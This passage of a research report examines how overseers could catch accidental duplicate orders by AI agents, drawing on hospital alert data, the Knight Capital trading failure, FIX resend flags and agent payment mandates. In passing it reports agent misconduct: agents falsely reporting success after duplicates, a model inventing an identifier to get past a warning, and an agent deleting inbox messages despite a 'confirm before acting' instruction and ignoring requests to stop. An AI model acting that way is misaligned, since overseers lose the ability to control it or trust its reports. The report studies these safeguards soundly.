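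Override rates elsewhere are often much higher. Two other studies in Poly and colleagues' review found rates of 95% and 96%. Alsaidan and colleagues examined two Saudi hospitals, where the system produced 3.5 million duplicate warnings in two and a half years, about 69 for every 100 medications ordered. Doctors overrode 94.7% of the warnings. Reviewers considered 32 of 37 sampled overrides appropriate, but with such a small sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 94%.

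The next table applies these percentages to 1,000 duplicate warnings in each setting, assuming that the overrides the reviewers checked were typical.

| | US inpatients | US outpatients | Saudi hospitals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appropriately overridden | 509 | 235 | 819 |
| Inappropriately overridden | 10 | 51 | 128 |
| Not overridden | 481 | 714 | 53 |
| Most that could have been real errors | 491 | 765 | 181 |

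In the last row, every warning that a doctor heeded counts as a real error. This may understate the share of false alarms, because some doctors may have given up an order that the patient needed. Even so, between 24% and 82% of the warnings were false alarms. Wetterneck told Today's Hospitalist that people tend to ignore warnings when more than 15% are false.

False alarms are hard to avoid when real errors are rare. Suppose a warning catches 90% of accidental duplicates and wrongly flags 5% of all other orders. These rates are invented, but the shares of duplicates in the next table come from the first and last weeks of Magid and colleagues' study.

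| Per 10,000 orders | First week (5.0% duplicates) | Last week (0.82% duplicates) |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental duplicates | 500 | 82 |
| Correct warnings | 450 | 74 |
| False alarms | 475 | 496 |
| Share of warnings that are correct | 49% | 13% |

The warning works equally well in both weeks, but doctors would have much less reason to trust it in the second. If an office agent accidentally duplicated only one order in a thousand, about 2% of the same program's alarms would be correct. Trofimov and Novikov's detectors had far higher precision in AppWorld, but they examined only runs where code had already failed, and about a quarter of those runs ended in harm.

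Better-targeted warnings can help. The New York hospital limited its warnings to high-risk and frequently used drugs. When it added warnings for diphenhydramine, an antihistamine, and metoclopramide, an anti-nausea drug, duplicates of both fell almost to zero.

Making people explain their overrides helps less. Doctors at the Saudi hospitals had to choose a reason from a menu whenever they overrode any type of warning. In 38% of cases they chose "no overridden reason selected", and in 43% "physician approved override", which gives no reason either. They typed their own text only 13,461 times, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". An office manager who has to approve an agent's every action might soon answer the same way.

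A hospital can also make a warning difficult to override, but this can delay treatment and may discourage tests that doctors want. Horng and colleagues cite a hospital where doctors had to phone the laboratory to repeat any of more than 1,200 tests. They did so in only 3% of cases, and the hospital saved $183,586 in two years, not counting doctors' time. In some of the other cases, doctors may have wanted the test but not enough to call. In a separate trial, a warning against combining warfarin with a particular antibiotic greatly reduced such orders but delayed treatment for four patients. The ethics board considered this serious enough to end the trial early.

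### Cancelled orders as a sign of error

Hospitals can learn about accidental orders from what clinicians do next. Adelman and colleagues (2013) developed the retract-and-reorder measure to find orders placed for the wrong patient. It searches the ordering system's records for cases where a clinician places an order, cancels it within 10 minutes, and places the same order for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. The cancellation suggests that the first order was a mistake, much as "Woops!" did for actions in the infant experiments.

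To test the measure, researchers phoned clinicians soon after the events and asked what had happened. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* reports that just over 76% of flagged events were wrong-patient orders. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026) extend the method to other mistakes in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*. If a clinician cancels an order and replaces it with one that differs in a single detail, that detail was probably the error. The next table compares this signal with simpler ones. The figure for voided orders comes from *Predicting self-intercepted medication ordering errors using machine learning*.

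| Signal | Share that were errors |
|---|---|
| Medication order cancelled within 45 minutes | 66% |
| Medication order that staff marked as void | About 70% |
| Order cancelled, then placed for another patient | About 76% |
| Order cancelled, then placed at a different frequency | 86% |

Most false alarms are sensible changes of mind. A test result may arrive just after the first order, or the pharmacy may have only a different tablet size. For the frequency measure, Spector and colleagues allowed 30 minutes to cancel an order and 10 to reorder, and found 13,186 events among 6.2 million orders. Shortening these limits to 5 and 2 minutes raised the accuracy from 86% to 90%, but left only 5,643 events.

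Retract-and-reorder does not measure accidental duplicates directly, because someone who cancels a surplus order has no reason to place it again. The wrong-patient measure has also sometimes raised a false alarm when a clinician cancelled a duplicate and then happened to order the same thing for another patient. The closest equivalent for duplicates is Horng and colleagues' rule, which looks for two identical orders and a cancellation.

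These signals are useful for audit. Spector and colleagues' hospitals processed 21.4 million orders in 2018, and clinicians cancelled 385,965 of them within half an hour, too many to review by hand. Phone interviews showed that interruptions caused 80.6% of wrong-patient orders, while clicks on the neighbouring name in a list, which many people had blamed, caused only 10.6%. The measure also made it practical to run a trial covering 12.1 million orders. The trial found that limiting clinicians to one open patient record, which national guidance had recommended, did not reduce wrong-patient orders.

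None of this can stop an error as it happens, because the signal appears only after the clinician has noticed and corrected it. If nobody notices an error, nobody cancels the order, and Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses errors that reach the patient. The interviews covered only flagged events, so they cannot show what share of all errors the measure finds.

An office could use cancellations in a similar way. If the manager often cancels second toner orders that follow a timeout, the overseer can use those cases to estimate the chance that the next such order is accidental. But the overseer should not count every uncancelled order as wanted. The manager may not notice a surplus cartridge until it arrives, or may decide it is not worth sending back.

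### Findings that may apply only to people

Some of these results would apply whether doctors or AI agents placed the orders, because they come from how the software compares orders or from simple arithmetic. A program that checks only active orders will miss a duplicate of a completed one, and when errors are rare, most alerts will be false alarms.

The override figures may not apply to AI agents. Reviewers agreed with 98% of inpatient overrides, perhaps because doctors knew their patients and could see why two orders made sense. An agent that overrides a duplicate warning may have lost the record of its first order, or may be trying to finish the task. In Trofimov and Novikov's pilot, a small model that received a warning about a reused identifier made up a new identifier and carried on. There is no evidence here that agents tire of warnings as doctors do, though the people who oversee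 agents probably will.

Handovers and interruptions also lead people to place duplicate orders. An agent can lose information when software summarizes its history or restores it from a checkpoint, but error rates at shift changes can't be used to estimate how often that loss leads to a duplicate.

The accuracy of retract-and-reorder depends on people noticing their own slips within minutes. Li's agents usually reported success after a duplicate, so an agent that makes this mistake may rarely cancel anything. Agents can also cancel and reorder for ordinary reasons, as when they empty a shopping cart and refill it after a failed attempt. Before an overseer relies on an agent's cancellations, someone would have to check a sample of them against what the user wanted, as the hospital researchers did by phone.

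## Repeated stock orders: Knight Capital and the rule on duplicative orders

Hospital software can warn a doctor and wait for an answer, but stockbrokers' software sends orders too quickly for that. Many of these orders are identical on purpose. To buy a large number of shares for a customer, a broker often places a series of smaller orders, sized to suit the shares on offer. Brokers call the customer's order the parent and the smaller ones its children. A child order that matches an earlier one is usually a deliberate repeat, so a match alone is poor evidence of a mistake.

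On 1 August 2012, software at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, kept sending small "child" orders to the market after it had filled the larger "parent" orders they came from. In 45 minutes it built up positions that eventually cost the firm more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the regulator, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes what went wrong. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

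### How the software lost count

The orders came from SMARS, a program that divided parent orders into smaller child orders and sent them to exchanges. One of its older functions, Power Peg, had counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005, Knight moved the counter earlier in the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

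In July 2012, Knight updated SMARS for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors' orders. Knight intended the new code to replace Power Peg, and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician did not copy the new code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. On 1 August, seven servers handled the flagged orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter.

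Suppose a customer wants 300 shares, and the program buys 100 at a time.

| Child order | Shares already bought | Program with a counter | Program without a counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | Buys 100 | Buys 100 |
| Second | 100 | Buys 100 | Buys 100 |
| Third | 200 | Buys 100 | Buys 100 |
| Fourth | 300 | Stops | Buys 100 |
| Fifth | 400 | – | Buys 100 |

In the last column, the second and third orders are deliberate repeats, while the fourth and fifth are accidental. All five can be identical, so comparing them would not show where the mistake began.

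Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders in this way. It obtained more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. Each parent order led to about 19,000 executions and 1.9 million shares on average. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were filled, but did not pass this on to SMARS. SMARS therefore didn't have the record that the orders were complete, much like an agent restored from a checkpoint saved before it finished its task.

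### Warnings that nobody acted on

The first signs of the fault were 97 emails that an internal system sent to staff, starting at about 8:01 a.m. They mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". A different group of orders, for pre-market trading, had triggered them. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. According to the SEC, the emails gave Knight a chance to find and fix the fault before the market opened at 9:30.

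After the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in an account that held trades Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. The monitoring screen did not display the limit or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. Because the account also held positions from other sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

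Knight's engineers then tried to repair the system while it was still trading. In one attempt, they made matters worse by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working, so incoming orders with the reused flag started Power Peg there too. The SEC faulted Knight for having no clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. An overseer that finds an agent repeating orders also has to choose between stopping it and looking for the cause first. Knight lost over $10 million a minute on average while it looked for the cause.

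### Which signals would have exposed the repeats

The most direct test would have been to compare the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it, but Knight had no control that did this. For a 300-share parent order, such a control would have stopped the fourth order in the table. It would have worked whatever caused the fault, so nobody would have needed to discover Power Peg first.

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface and two other systems, but these all checked parent orders before they reached SMARS, and the parent orders were fine. An overseer that checks only what an agent proposes would likewise miss automatic retries by the software that carries out those proposals.

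The growing positions were another strong signal. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in 74 others. The account's $2 million limit applied to purchases and sales added together, and the total of $6.65 billion was over 3,000 times that limit. If the positions grew at an even pace, they would have passed the limit in less than a second. Subtracting sales from purchases would have given a final figure of only $350 million, because most of the mistakes would have cancelled out.

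The rate of trading is harder to interpret because the overseer has to know how much work there is to do. SMARS normally accounted for 1% or more of trading in listed US shares, so thousands of orders a minute would not have been unusual. Roughly 1,500 executions a second is far too many for 212 small orders, but might be reasonable for a router handling a full day's customer orders.

Checks on individual orders would have revealed much less. A child order for a modest number of shares at about the market price looks valid whether or not the parent has already been filled. Knight had a rule that kept order prices within 9.5% of the best quote at the time the parent arrived, but it did not cover orders for the opening auction that came in before the opening, which included the 212 orders. The rule also would not have stopped accidental orders in a stock whose price had barely moved. In 75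 of the 154 stocks, Knight made up more than a fifth of trading and contributed to price moves of over 5%, but by the time prices had moved that far, the orders had already done harm.

### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had adopted a rule to prevent this kind of accident less than two years earlier. Rule 15c3-5, known as the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange or a similar trading system. These brokers must have controls "reasonably designed" to reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, that have an unreasonable price or size, or "that indicate duplicative orders". The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the agency's first under the rule.

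The controls have to act before an order reaches the exchange. In *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014), SEC staff rejected letting a suspect order through and immediately cancelling it, because the order might execute before the cancellation.

The rule does not set the number of matching orders at which a broker must step in. When the SEC proposed it, the New York Stock Exchange warned that firms would struggle to set suitable thresholds, and a securities industry association worried that brokers might reject orders that were not duplicates. The SEC kept the requirement in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010) but left firms some flexibility, telling them to consider the type of customer and the customer's trading patterns and order history. Controls for high-frequency traders, whose computers place and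 cancel orders very rapidly, could be "more tolerant" than those for individual investors.

This is sensible advice for making an initial estimate of whether repeated orders are deliberate. But it offers the least protection with high-frequency programs, where a fault can do the most damage, because a malfunctioning program may look much like one that is working properly. A customer's history also cannot show that their software has developed a new fault.

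### How high a threshold is too high

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokerage industry's own regulator, has since criticised how J.P. Morgan set its control for duplicate orders. The control compared orders by stock, quantity, and whether they were buys or sells. According to FX News Group's *J.P. Morgan Securities to pay $750,000 to Nasdaq and FINRA*, it blocked orders only when more than 50,000 matching orders went out within two seconds, and it counted each connection to an outside trading venue separately. Regulators considered this threshold too high to be effective, and the firm had no documented reason for it. The settlement, which Nicodemus (2023) reported that May, also covered weaknesses in J.P. Morgan's checks on price and size.

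Such a threshold could let through large errors. Knight's executions averaged about 3,000 every two seconds across all 154 stocks, so J.P. Morgan's control would not have stopped Knight unless it sent far more orders than it executed. In March 2020, one of J.P. Morgan's own algorithms resumed after a pause without refreshing its market data and sent over 80,000 orders in less than a minute. Spread evenly over a minute, that would be about 2,700 every two seconds, which is also below the threshold. The exchanges returned the orders unfilled because their prices were out of date.

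Thresholds should vary rather than be low for everyone. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* recommends tailoring duplicate controls to the product, order type and situation, and calibrating them to the firm's business and market conditions. It also criticises firms for not considering their separate controls together. FX News Group's *Morgan Stanley to pay $1M fine for alleged violations of FINRA rules* describes another case, in which a firm applied one standard limit to a whole group of customers without documenting why. A firm can therefore permit many identical orders, but it should be able to explain why that number is normal for that customer.

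European rules on algorithmic trading add a simpler safeguard. Under the chapter *Resilience of Trading Systems*, firms must limit how many times a trading strategy can run. Once a strategy reaches its limit, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This can stop a runaway program without assessing individual orders, if the limit is well chosen. ESMA, the EU's securities markets regulator, accepts in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) that the safeguard may not be relevant to strategies that do not repeat in a preset way. A firm that leaves it out must justify this in its annual self-assessment.

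ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which a trader can. It recommends that overriding a soft block take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. FINRA recommends that staff record why they released an order and that a supervisor review the reasons. Doctors at the Saudi hospitals entered meaningless reasons, which suggests that the review matters.

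### Two flags for messages that may be repeats

Some repeats come from the connection between two firms. Many firms exchange orders using the Financial Information eXchange protocol, or FIX, which numbers every message in a session. A broker that receives messages 1 and 3 can tell that 2 is missing and request it. FIX has one flag for messages that the connection software resends and another for orders that the trading program resends. The table is based on the FIX Trading Community's *Technical Specification* (2020).

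| | PossDupFlag | PossResend |
|---|---|---|
| What sends the message again | The connection software | The trading program |
| Usual reason | The receiver requested a missing message, or the sender cannot tell whether it arrived | Nobody has acknowledged the order |
| Message number | The original one | A new one |
| What the receiver must do | Ignore the message if it has already processed that number, and otherwise process it | Find out whether it already has the order |

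The broker therefore needs little judgement to handle PossDupFlag. If it has already processed message 2, it discards the second copy. When the broker requests an old order, the sender must decide whether to resend it, because the market may have moved. FIX allows the sender to skip it. The same caution applies to an overseer that permits every retry of a failed action. Even if a toner order never reached the supplier, the manager may have bought a cartridge elsewhere in the meantime.

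A sender uses the PossResend flag when it resends an order that has gone unacknowledged for so long that it suspects the order never arrived. The resent message has a new message number, so the broker's connection software treats it as new and passes the flag to the trading program, which must look inside the message. According to OnixS's *Message Delivery*, the contents should be exactly the same as before, including the order number. A FIX test case quoted by Johansson in *How to handle PossResend?* specifies that the broker can ignore the message if it has already seen that order number.

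A possible resend is harder to judge when its order number is new but its details match an earlier order. An older version of FIX told brokers to compare both the order number and details such as the stock and quantity. In *New Order Single and PossResend*, on the FIX forum, Sandén asked why the number was not enough, since it has to be unique during the trading day. Ryan Pierce replied that it should be enough. If a customer orders 200 Cisco shares under number 1, then sends a possible resend for 200 under number 2, Pierce would expect the broker to buy 400. Pierce thought comparing the details might help if the customer had placed the first order by telephone, because that order would have no electronic number to match. Another participant thought the details had to be checked because a resend always carried a new order number, but later accepted a correction.

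An AI agent could easily produce this harder case. After a restart, the agents Zheng and colleagues tested made up a new reference number for each payment. If such an agent marked its second payment as a possible resend, the bank would know the agent was unsure but could not use the new number to find the first payment. It would have to decide whether two requests with the same amount and recipient meant one payment or two. FIX lets firms agree to replace PossResend with a lasting unique identifier, which works like an idempotency key. Some systems do not accept the PossResend flag. CME Group's *Market Data Session / Order Session Tag 97-PossResend Verification Test* checks that clients' messages leave it out.

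When two firms reset their session, message numbering starts again from 1, so the receiver can no longer use the numbers to recognise an earlier message. FIX warns that if the two firms have not both prepared for a reset when they connect, it can lead to "order overfills", in which a customer gets more than they ordered.

Neither flag would have exposed the fault at Knight. Both require the sending system to identify a message as a possible repeat, and SMARS was creating new orders because it had no count of the old ones.

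### Counting against an authorised quantity

An overseer that knows how many effects the user wants can often avoid judging individual repeats. Let A be the authorised quantity, F the quantity already fulfilled, O the quantity in orders that may still take effect, and n the quantity in the next order. The overseer allows the next order only if

F + O + n ≤ A

The total cannot exceed A even if every outstanding order then succeeds. This holds as long as every order passes through the same count, each order takes effect at most once, and the overseer removes an order from O only when it has been fulfilled or can no longer take effect.

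Suppose the manager wants five toner cartridges. The supplier has confirmed three, and a fourth order has timed out. The overseer can allow one more order, because 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, but must refuse any after that. If it counted only confirmed orders, it would allow two more, and the office would have six cartridges if the timed-out order went through.

The drawback of counting outstanding orders is that if the order that timed out actually failed, the office will have only four cartridges until someone finds out. Counting doesn't show whether the order went through, but it ensures that the uncertainty leads to a shortage instead of a surplus. Resending the order under its original idempotency key avoids both and adds nothing to O.

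Brokers raised a similar objection to the Market Access Rule. One proposed that firms measure their exposure only from completed trades. The SEC refused, because exposure can build up quickly. But it recognised that some strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so it let firms discount outstanding orders according to how likely they were to execute, provided they kept checking their estimates. If a strategy usually completes 5% of its orders, $1 million of outstanding orders might count as $50,000. This works for a credit limit, where some error is tolerable, but it would be a poor way to count toner, because most orders succeed and the manager wants an exact number.

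The count also has to cover everyone who can place an order. The SEC gives the example of a broker with a $1 million limit for a customer who trades on five exchanges. The broker can set a limit of $200,000 on each, but cannot raise one limit because the customer has not used another. Two office agents with a shared allowance of six cartridges could have three each, or check a common count before every order. If each checked the full allowance against only its own purchases, they could buy twelve between them. The limit must also hold when an order is split into smaller ones, and ESMA warns against letting traders get round limits this way.

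A spending ceiling is a weaker check on accidental repeat orders than an exact quantity. If the manager wants one cartridge but has given the agent a monthly toner budget for six, the accidental 10:04 order will go through. If the agent kept ordering, the budget would stop it only after six cartridges, five of them unwanted. Knight's $2 million limit was such a ceiling, whereas each parent order gave an exact number of shares.

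Even a correct total can hide a mistake if it combines counts that should be kept separate. Suppose the manager wants one cartridge for the third floor and one for the copy room, and the agent sends two to the third floor. The total is right, but one cartridge is a duplicate and another is missing. To catch this, the overseer needs a separate count for each destination, just as a broker needs one for each parent order. If the agent then submits the copy-room order, the overseer should let it through, even though it brings the total to three.

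## Users who say in advance what may be repeated: payment mandates and approvals

An overseer can check the number of orders against an authorised quantity only if someone has stated that quantity. A user can do this by declaring explicitly, before or at the time of the action, how many effects they want and of what kind. Payment companies are now designing declarations that a user signs and a shop's software can check.

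One such design is the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google announced in September 2025. In April 2026, Google donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that develops open standards, as the company's *We're donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance* explains. The alliance is using AP2 and a design from Mastercard as a starting point for its own specifications. Version 0.2 of AP2, which covers purchases made while the user is away, was still the documented version on 20 November 2026, according to *ActWithin* (2026).

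### What the user signs and who checks it

AP2 calls a signed permission a mandate. A Checkout Mandate covers what the agent may buy, and goes to the shop. A Payment Mandate covers the payment, and goes to the credential provider (the company that holds the user's card details, such as a digital wallet) and to the shop's payment processor. If the user is present, AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has them approve one exact purchase:

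1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs a record of its contents.
2. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary software with no language model.
3. The user reads the details there and confirms, for instance with a fingerprint. The software then signs the mandates.
4. The agent shows the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which checks it and returns a payment token.
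5. The agent gives the shop this token and the Checkout Mandate. The shop checks that the mandate matches the current cart and asks its processor to take the payment.
6. The processor checks that the payment belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Both mandates contain a hash, a short code computed from the shop's signed record, so they fit only that checkout. AP2 calls them closed.

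A user who will be away signs open mandates instead. These contain limits, such as acceptable products and a maximum price, and name a cryptographic key that belongs to the agent. When the agent later finds a suitable cart, it signs closed mandates with that key and presents them with the open ones. The shop also checks the cart against every limit in the open Checkout Mandate, and the credential provider does the same for the payment. If software doesn't recognise a limit, it must treat that limit as failed.

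AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* requires that, before the user leaves, the agent repeat back what it thinks it should buy and the user confirm it. One example is a request for two concert tickets near the stage for no more than $1,000, which specifies both the number of tickets and the maximum total price.

### How many purchases a mandate allows

An open Checkout Mandate can list the acceptable products and the exact quantity of each. If the mandate specifies one toner cartridge, a cart with two fails the check, which would catch an agent that reran its code and added the cartridge twice. But the check covers only one cart, so a second order at 10:04, with one cartridge in a new cart, would pass.

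AP2 tries to prevent that second order by restricting what the agent can sign. Once the agent has signed a closed mandate, it must not sign another under the same open mandate until it receives a receipt showing that the first was rejected. After a successful purchase, the agent narrows the open mandate or stops using it. If the first order times out, no receipt arrives and the agent has to wait, so the user may run short.

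The rule depends mainly on software on the agent's side. AP2 suggests that ordinary code should check each closed mandate before the agent's key signs it, and requires that the language model cannot tamper with the receipts. Credential providers, card networks and processors may reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to. *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (2026) criticised an earlier version of AP2 for not requiring the parties checking a mandate to enforce single use when agents retry. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026) lists rejecting any closed mandate that has already been used as a security requirement. This check would still work if a crash returned the agent to a checkpoint from before its first order, provided the shop or the credential provider kept the list of used mandates.

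For purchases that the user does want repeated, AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines several limits:

- a frequency, which is either "on demand" or an interval from daily to annual
- a maximum number of payments
- a range for each payment and a budget for all of them together
- the earliest and latest dates for a payment
- an expiry time for the mandate itself

A user could therefore authorise up to twelve monthly payments totalling no more than $1,000. There is no separate setting for single use. *Beyond the Mandate* treats an open mandate as reusable only if its recurrence and budget limits allow reuse.

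The wording of two of these limits leaves room for error. A payment passes the count limit if the maximum is "greater than or equal to the current occurrences". A maximum of one therefore allows one payment if that number includes the payment under review, but two if it includes only earlier payments, which is the mistake the limit should prevent. The frequency rule measures time from the previous presentation of a mandate, whether or not that payment succeeded. Read literally, it would make an agent with a weekly mandate wait a week to retry a failed payment.

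These limits are also part of the Payment Mandate, while the shop checks the Checkout Mandate. A user who wants five cartridges cannot sign one Checkout Mandate for five and have the agent buy them in separate orders. According to AP2's documentation, a future extension could allow this, but its designers would first have to work out how to prevent duplicate orders.

### Two other schemes

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft with a similar structure, has a user either confirm a final purchase or sign limits for an agent to work within. Borthwick lists its limits in an Internet-Draft, a proposal for an internet standard. Agentic Commerce's *Delegate payment* describes a simpler arrangement, in which an agent pays with a token that has a fixed allowance.

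| | AP2 | Verifiable Intent | Agentic Commerce Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of payments | Optional maximum | Recurrence limits | One |
| Total spending | Optional budget | Optional budget | Maximum for the one payment |
| Expiry | Optional, and as soon as practical | About 15 minutes if the user confirms the purchase, 24 hours to 30 days if the agent acts alone | Required |
| Link to one checkout | Hash of the shop's record | Hash of the shop's record | Checkout session number |

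The Agentic Commerce Protocol leaves the least to interpret because it so far supports only one kind of allowance, "one_time". A user who wants a monthly delivery would need a new allowance each month. This part of the protocol also accepts an idempotency key, which prevents duplicate payment tokens but not duplicate purchases.

Verifiable Intent distinguishes limits that software enforces, such as the amount and the payee, from descriptions that only inform, such as a product's colour or size. If a user wants one blue mug and one red one, and only the description gives the colour, the software will not detect that the agent has bought the blue mug twice. In the draft's example of a delegated purchase, the user asks for a racket and "some balls" for under $300. If the agent bought a second tin by mistake, the request would not show that it was one too many.

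A limit can also restrict the wrong thing. In an example from the payment company Dakota, the mandate for a one-off payment allows one payment per recipient. That suits a single bill, but it would block a second order from the same shop even if the user wanted both orders.

### Two identical gifts for one address

Suppose a user wants to send the same jigsaw to each of two twins, Ana and Ben, who live together. The agent might place two orders with the same product, price and address, which is just what an accidental repeat would look like. This declaration would settle most cases:

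> Buy two of the 500-piece map jigsaw from Hill Toys, one for Ana and one for Ben, and send both to 14 Mill Lane. Two is the total, whether you place one order or two. Spend no more than $60 including delivery. If you can't tell whether an order went through, count it as placed and let me know. This permission ends on Friday at 6 p.m.

The overseer now has a number to compare with the log.

| What the log shows | Decision on the latest order |
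|---|---|
| One confirmed order, then an identical one | Allow it, because the total is two |
| One order that timed out, then an identical one | Allow it, because the total is at most two |
| One order that timed out, one confirmed order, then a third | Refuse it, and tell the user that a jigsaw may be missing |
| One confirmed order for two jigsaws, then an order for one | Refuse it |

In the second row, the overseer doesn't need to know whether the agent was retrying Ana's order or placing Ben's. The names matter little anyway, since the jigsaws are identical and go to the same house. If the agent labelled both for Ana, the user would have to correct a gift tag but wouldn't have an extra jigsaw.

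The simplest way to express this in AP2 is an open Checkout Mandate for two jigsaws. The shop matches the items in the cart to the items in the mandate, and the number of matches must equal the number of items in each. A cart with one jigsaw fails because it gives only one of the two required matches, and a cart with three fails because only two of its items can be matched. Two separate orders for one jigsaw each would also fail, so if the agent had to order separately, the user would have to sign separate mandates for Ana's gift and Ben's. If the agent used Ben's mandate to retry Ana's order, it could still buy no more than two jigsaws in total, provided each mandate worked only once.

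Now suppose the user wrote only "Buy gifts for the twins", and the log shows the same two orders. The agent may have bought one jigsaw for each twin. It may have chosen one jigsaw for them to share, then ordered it again after a timeout. Or it may have bought a jigsaw for Ana, lost the record of the purchase, and bought it again, still intending to buy Ben a different present.

| Question | What the overseer could use to answer it |
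|---|---|
| Who are the twins, and where do they live? | The user's contacts and past orders |
| Does each twin get a gift, or do they share? | The plural "gifts", which suggests at least two but does not rule out two gifts to share |
| How many gifts does each twin get? | Past birthdays, if there are any records |
| Should the gifts match? | Past birthdays, or the agent's reasoning before it chose |
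| When is the task finished? | Nothing in the request |

The overseer can probably look up the first answer. The overseer has to infer the next three, and the evidence for them is weak enough that asking the user one question would often be better.

Even in the detailed declaration, the user did not specify whether a different jigsaw would do if the map were out of stock, or whether a replacement for a damaged one would count towards the two.

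### How a signed declaration can still be wrong

In AP2, the agent drafts the mandate that the user signs. If the user asks for "gifts for the twins" and the agent takes this to mean one jigsaw to share, it writes a quantity of one. If the user then approves the mandate without reading it closely, the shop's checks will reject a cart with two. The signature proves only that the user approved the text, which may not match what they wanted. The trusted surface and the agent's spoken or written summary give the user a chance to notice the mistake. A shop that is unsure what the user wants can also require them to come back and confirm.

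An instruction that exists only in the agent's prompt gives weaker protection because no other software enforces it. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and did not stop when told to. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), several software practitioners described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked. For example, an agent with permission to buy from Hill Toys can buy a third jigsaw without breaking any rule about where it may shop.

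Circumstances can also change after the user signs. If Ana's parents mention on Wednesday that she already has the jigsaw, the mandate still remains valid until Friday. Borthwick proposes a separate group of limits that would depend on conditions at the time of purchase, because the existing limits cover only the purchase and its payment. Such a limit might stop the order if a gift registry showed that somebody had already bought the jigsaw, but it could not account for an unrecorded conversation.

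A short expiry reduces this risk. AP2 recommends the shortest time that will let the agent finish its task, and the sample mandates in its documentation last an hour. An hour is enough to buy a jigsaw that is in stock, but not concert tickets that go on sale next month. AP2 also recommends giving users a way to manage their active mandates, so they don't have to remember what they have signed.

Replacing a declaration can create duplicates if the count starts again. Dakota's customers once had to cancel a mandate and create another to change its limit, and the new one did not count earlier spending. Dakota now carries that spending over, so an agent that has spent 9,000 of a 10,000 monthly limit has 11,000 left after the limit rises to 20,000. Likewise, if the agent has bought two jigsaws and the user raises the total to three, it should buy one more. A new mandate for three that started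 counting from zero would let it buy five altogether.

### Approvals given by habit

Many agents ask for permission before each risky step instead of relying on what the user declared in advance. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported 97%. Most of the prompts were probably for safe, routine commands, so the high approval rates don't by themselves show that users were careless.

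A test with commands known to be dangerous is more informative. According to the software vendor Hyrax, which relays Anthropic's results, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic used these results to justify making automated review the default in its own product, and dangerous commands differ from duplicate orders. Still, the decline over a session fits with people having stopped reading the prompts.

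These figures suggest that an approval is only weak evidence that the user wants a repeat. Suppose that people approve every repeat they want, and approve unwanted repeats as often as the testers approved dangerous commands, which was 86.4% of the time. An approval then multiplies the odds that a repeat is wanted by 1/0.864, or about 1.16, which raises a 50% chance to 54%. Late in a long session, when the approval rate is 95%, the multiplier is 1/0.95, which raises a 50% chance to only 51%. A refusal would be much stronger evidence that the repeat is unwanted.

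Approval prompts also drive people to switch them off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative, for example because it showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. Some reports involved both.

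Yan tested whether rules set in advance would do better. 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved each action, another relied on automated review, and the third chose a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

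The group with rules blocked the smallest share of unwanted actions, 20.1 percentage points less than the group that approved each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most of the decisions came back to them. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. The rules cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but did not reliably save time once Yan included the time spent setting them.

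This warning applies only to declarations that postpone the decision. Neither a rule to "ask before spending money" nor a rule to allow spending specifies how many jigsaws the user wants. Yan also built software to sort tools into such categories, but it classified each tool by its general abilities and did not inspect individual calls, so it would give a second jigsaw order the same label as the first.

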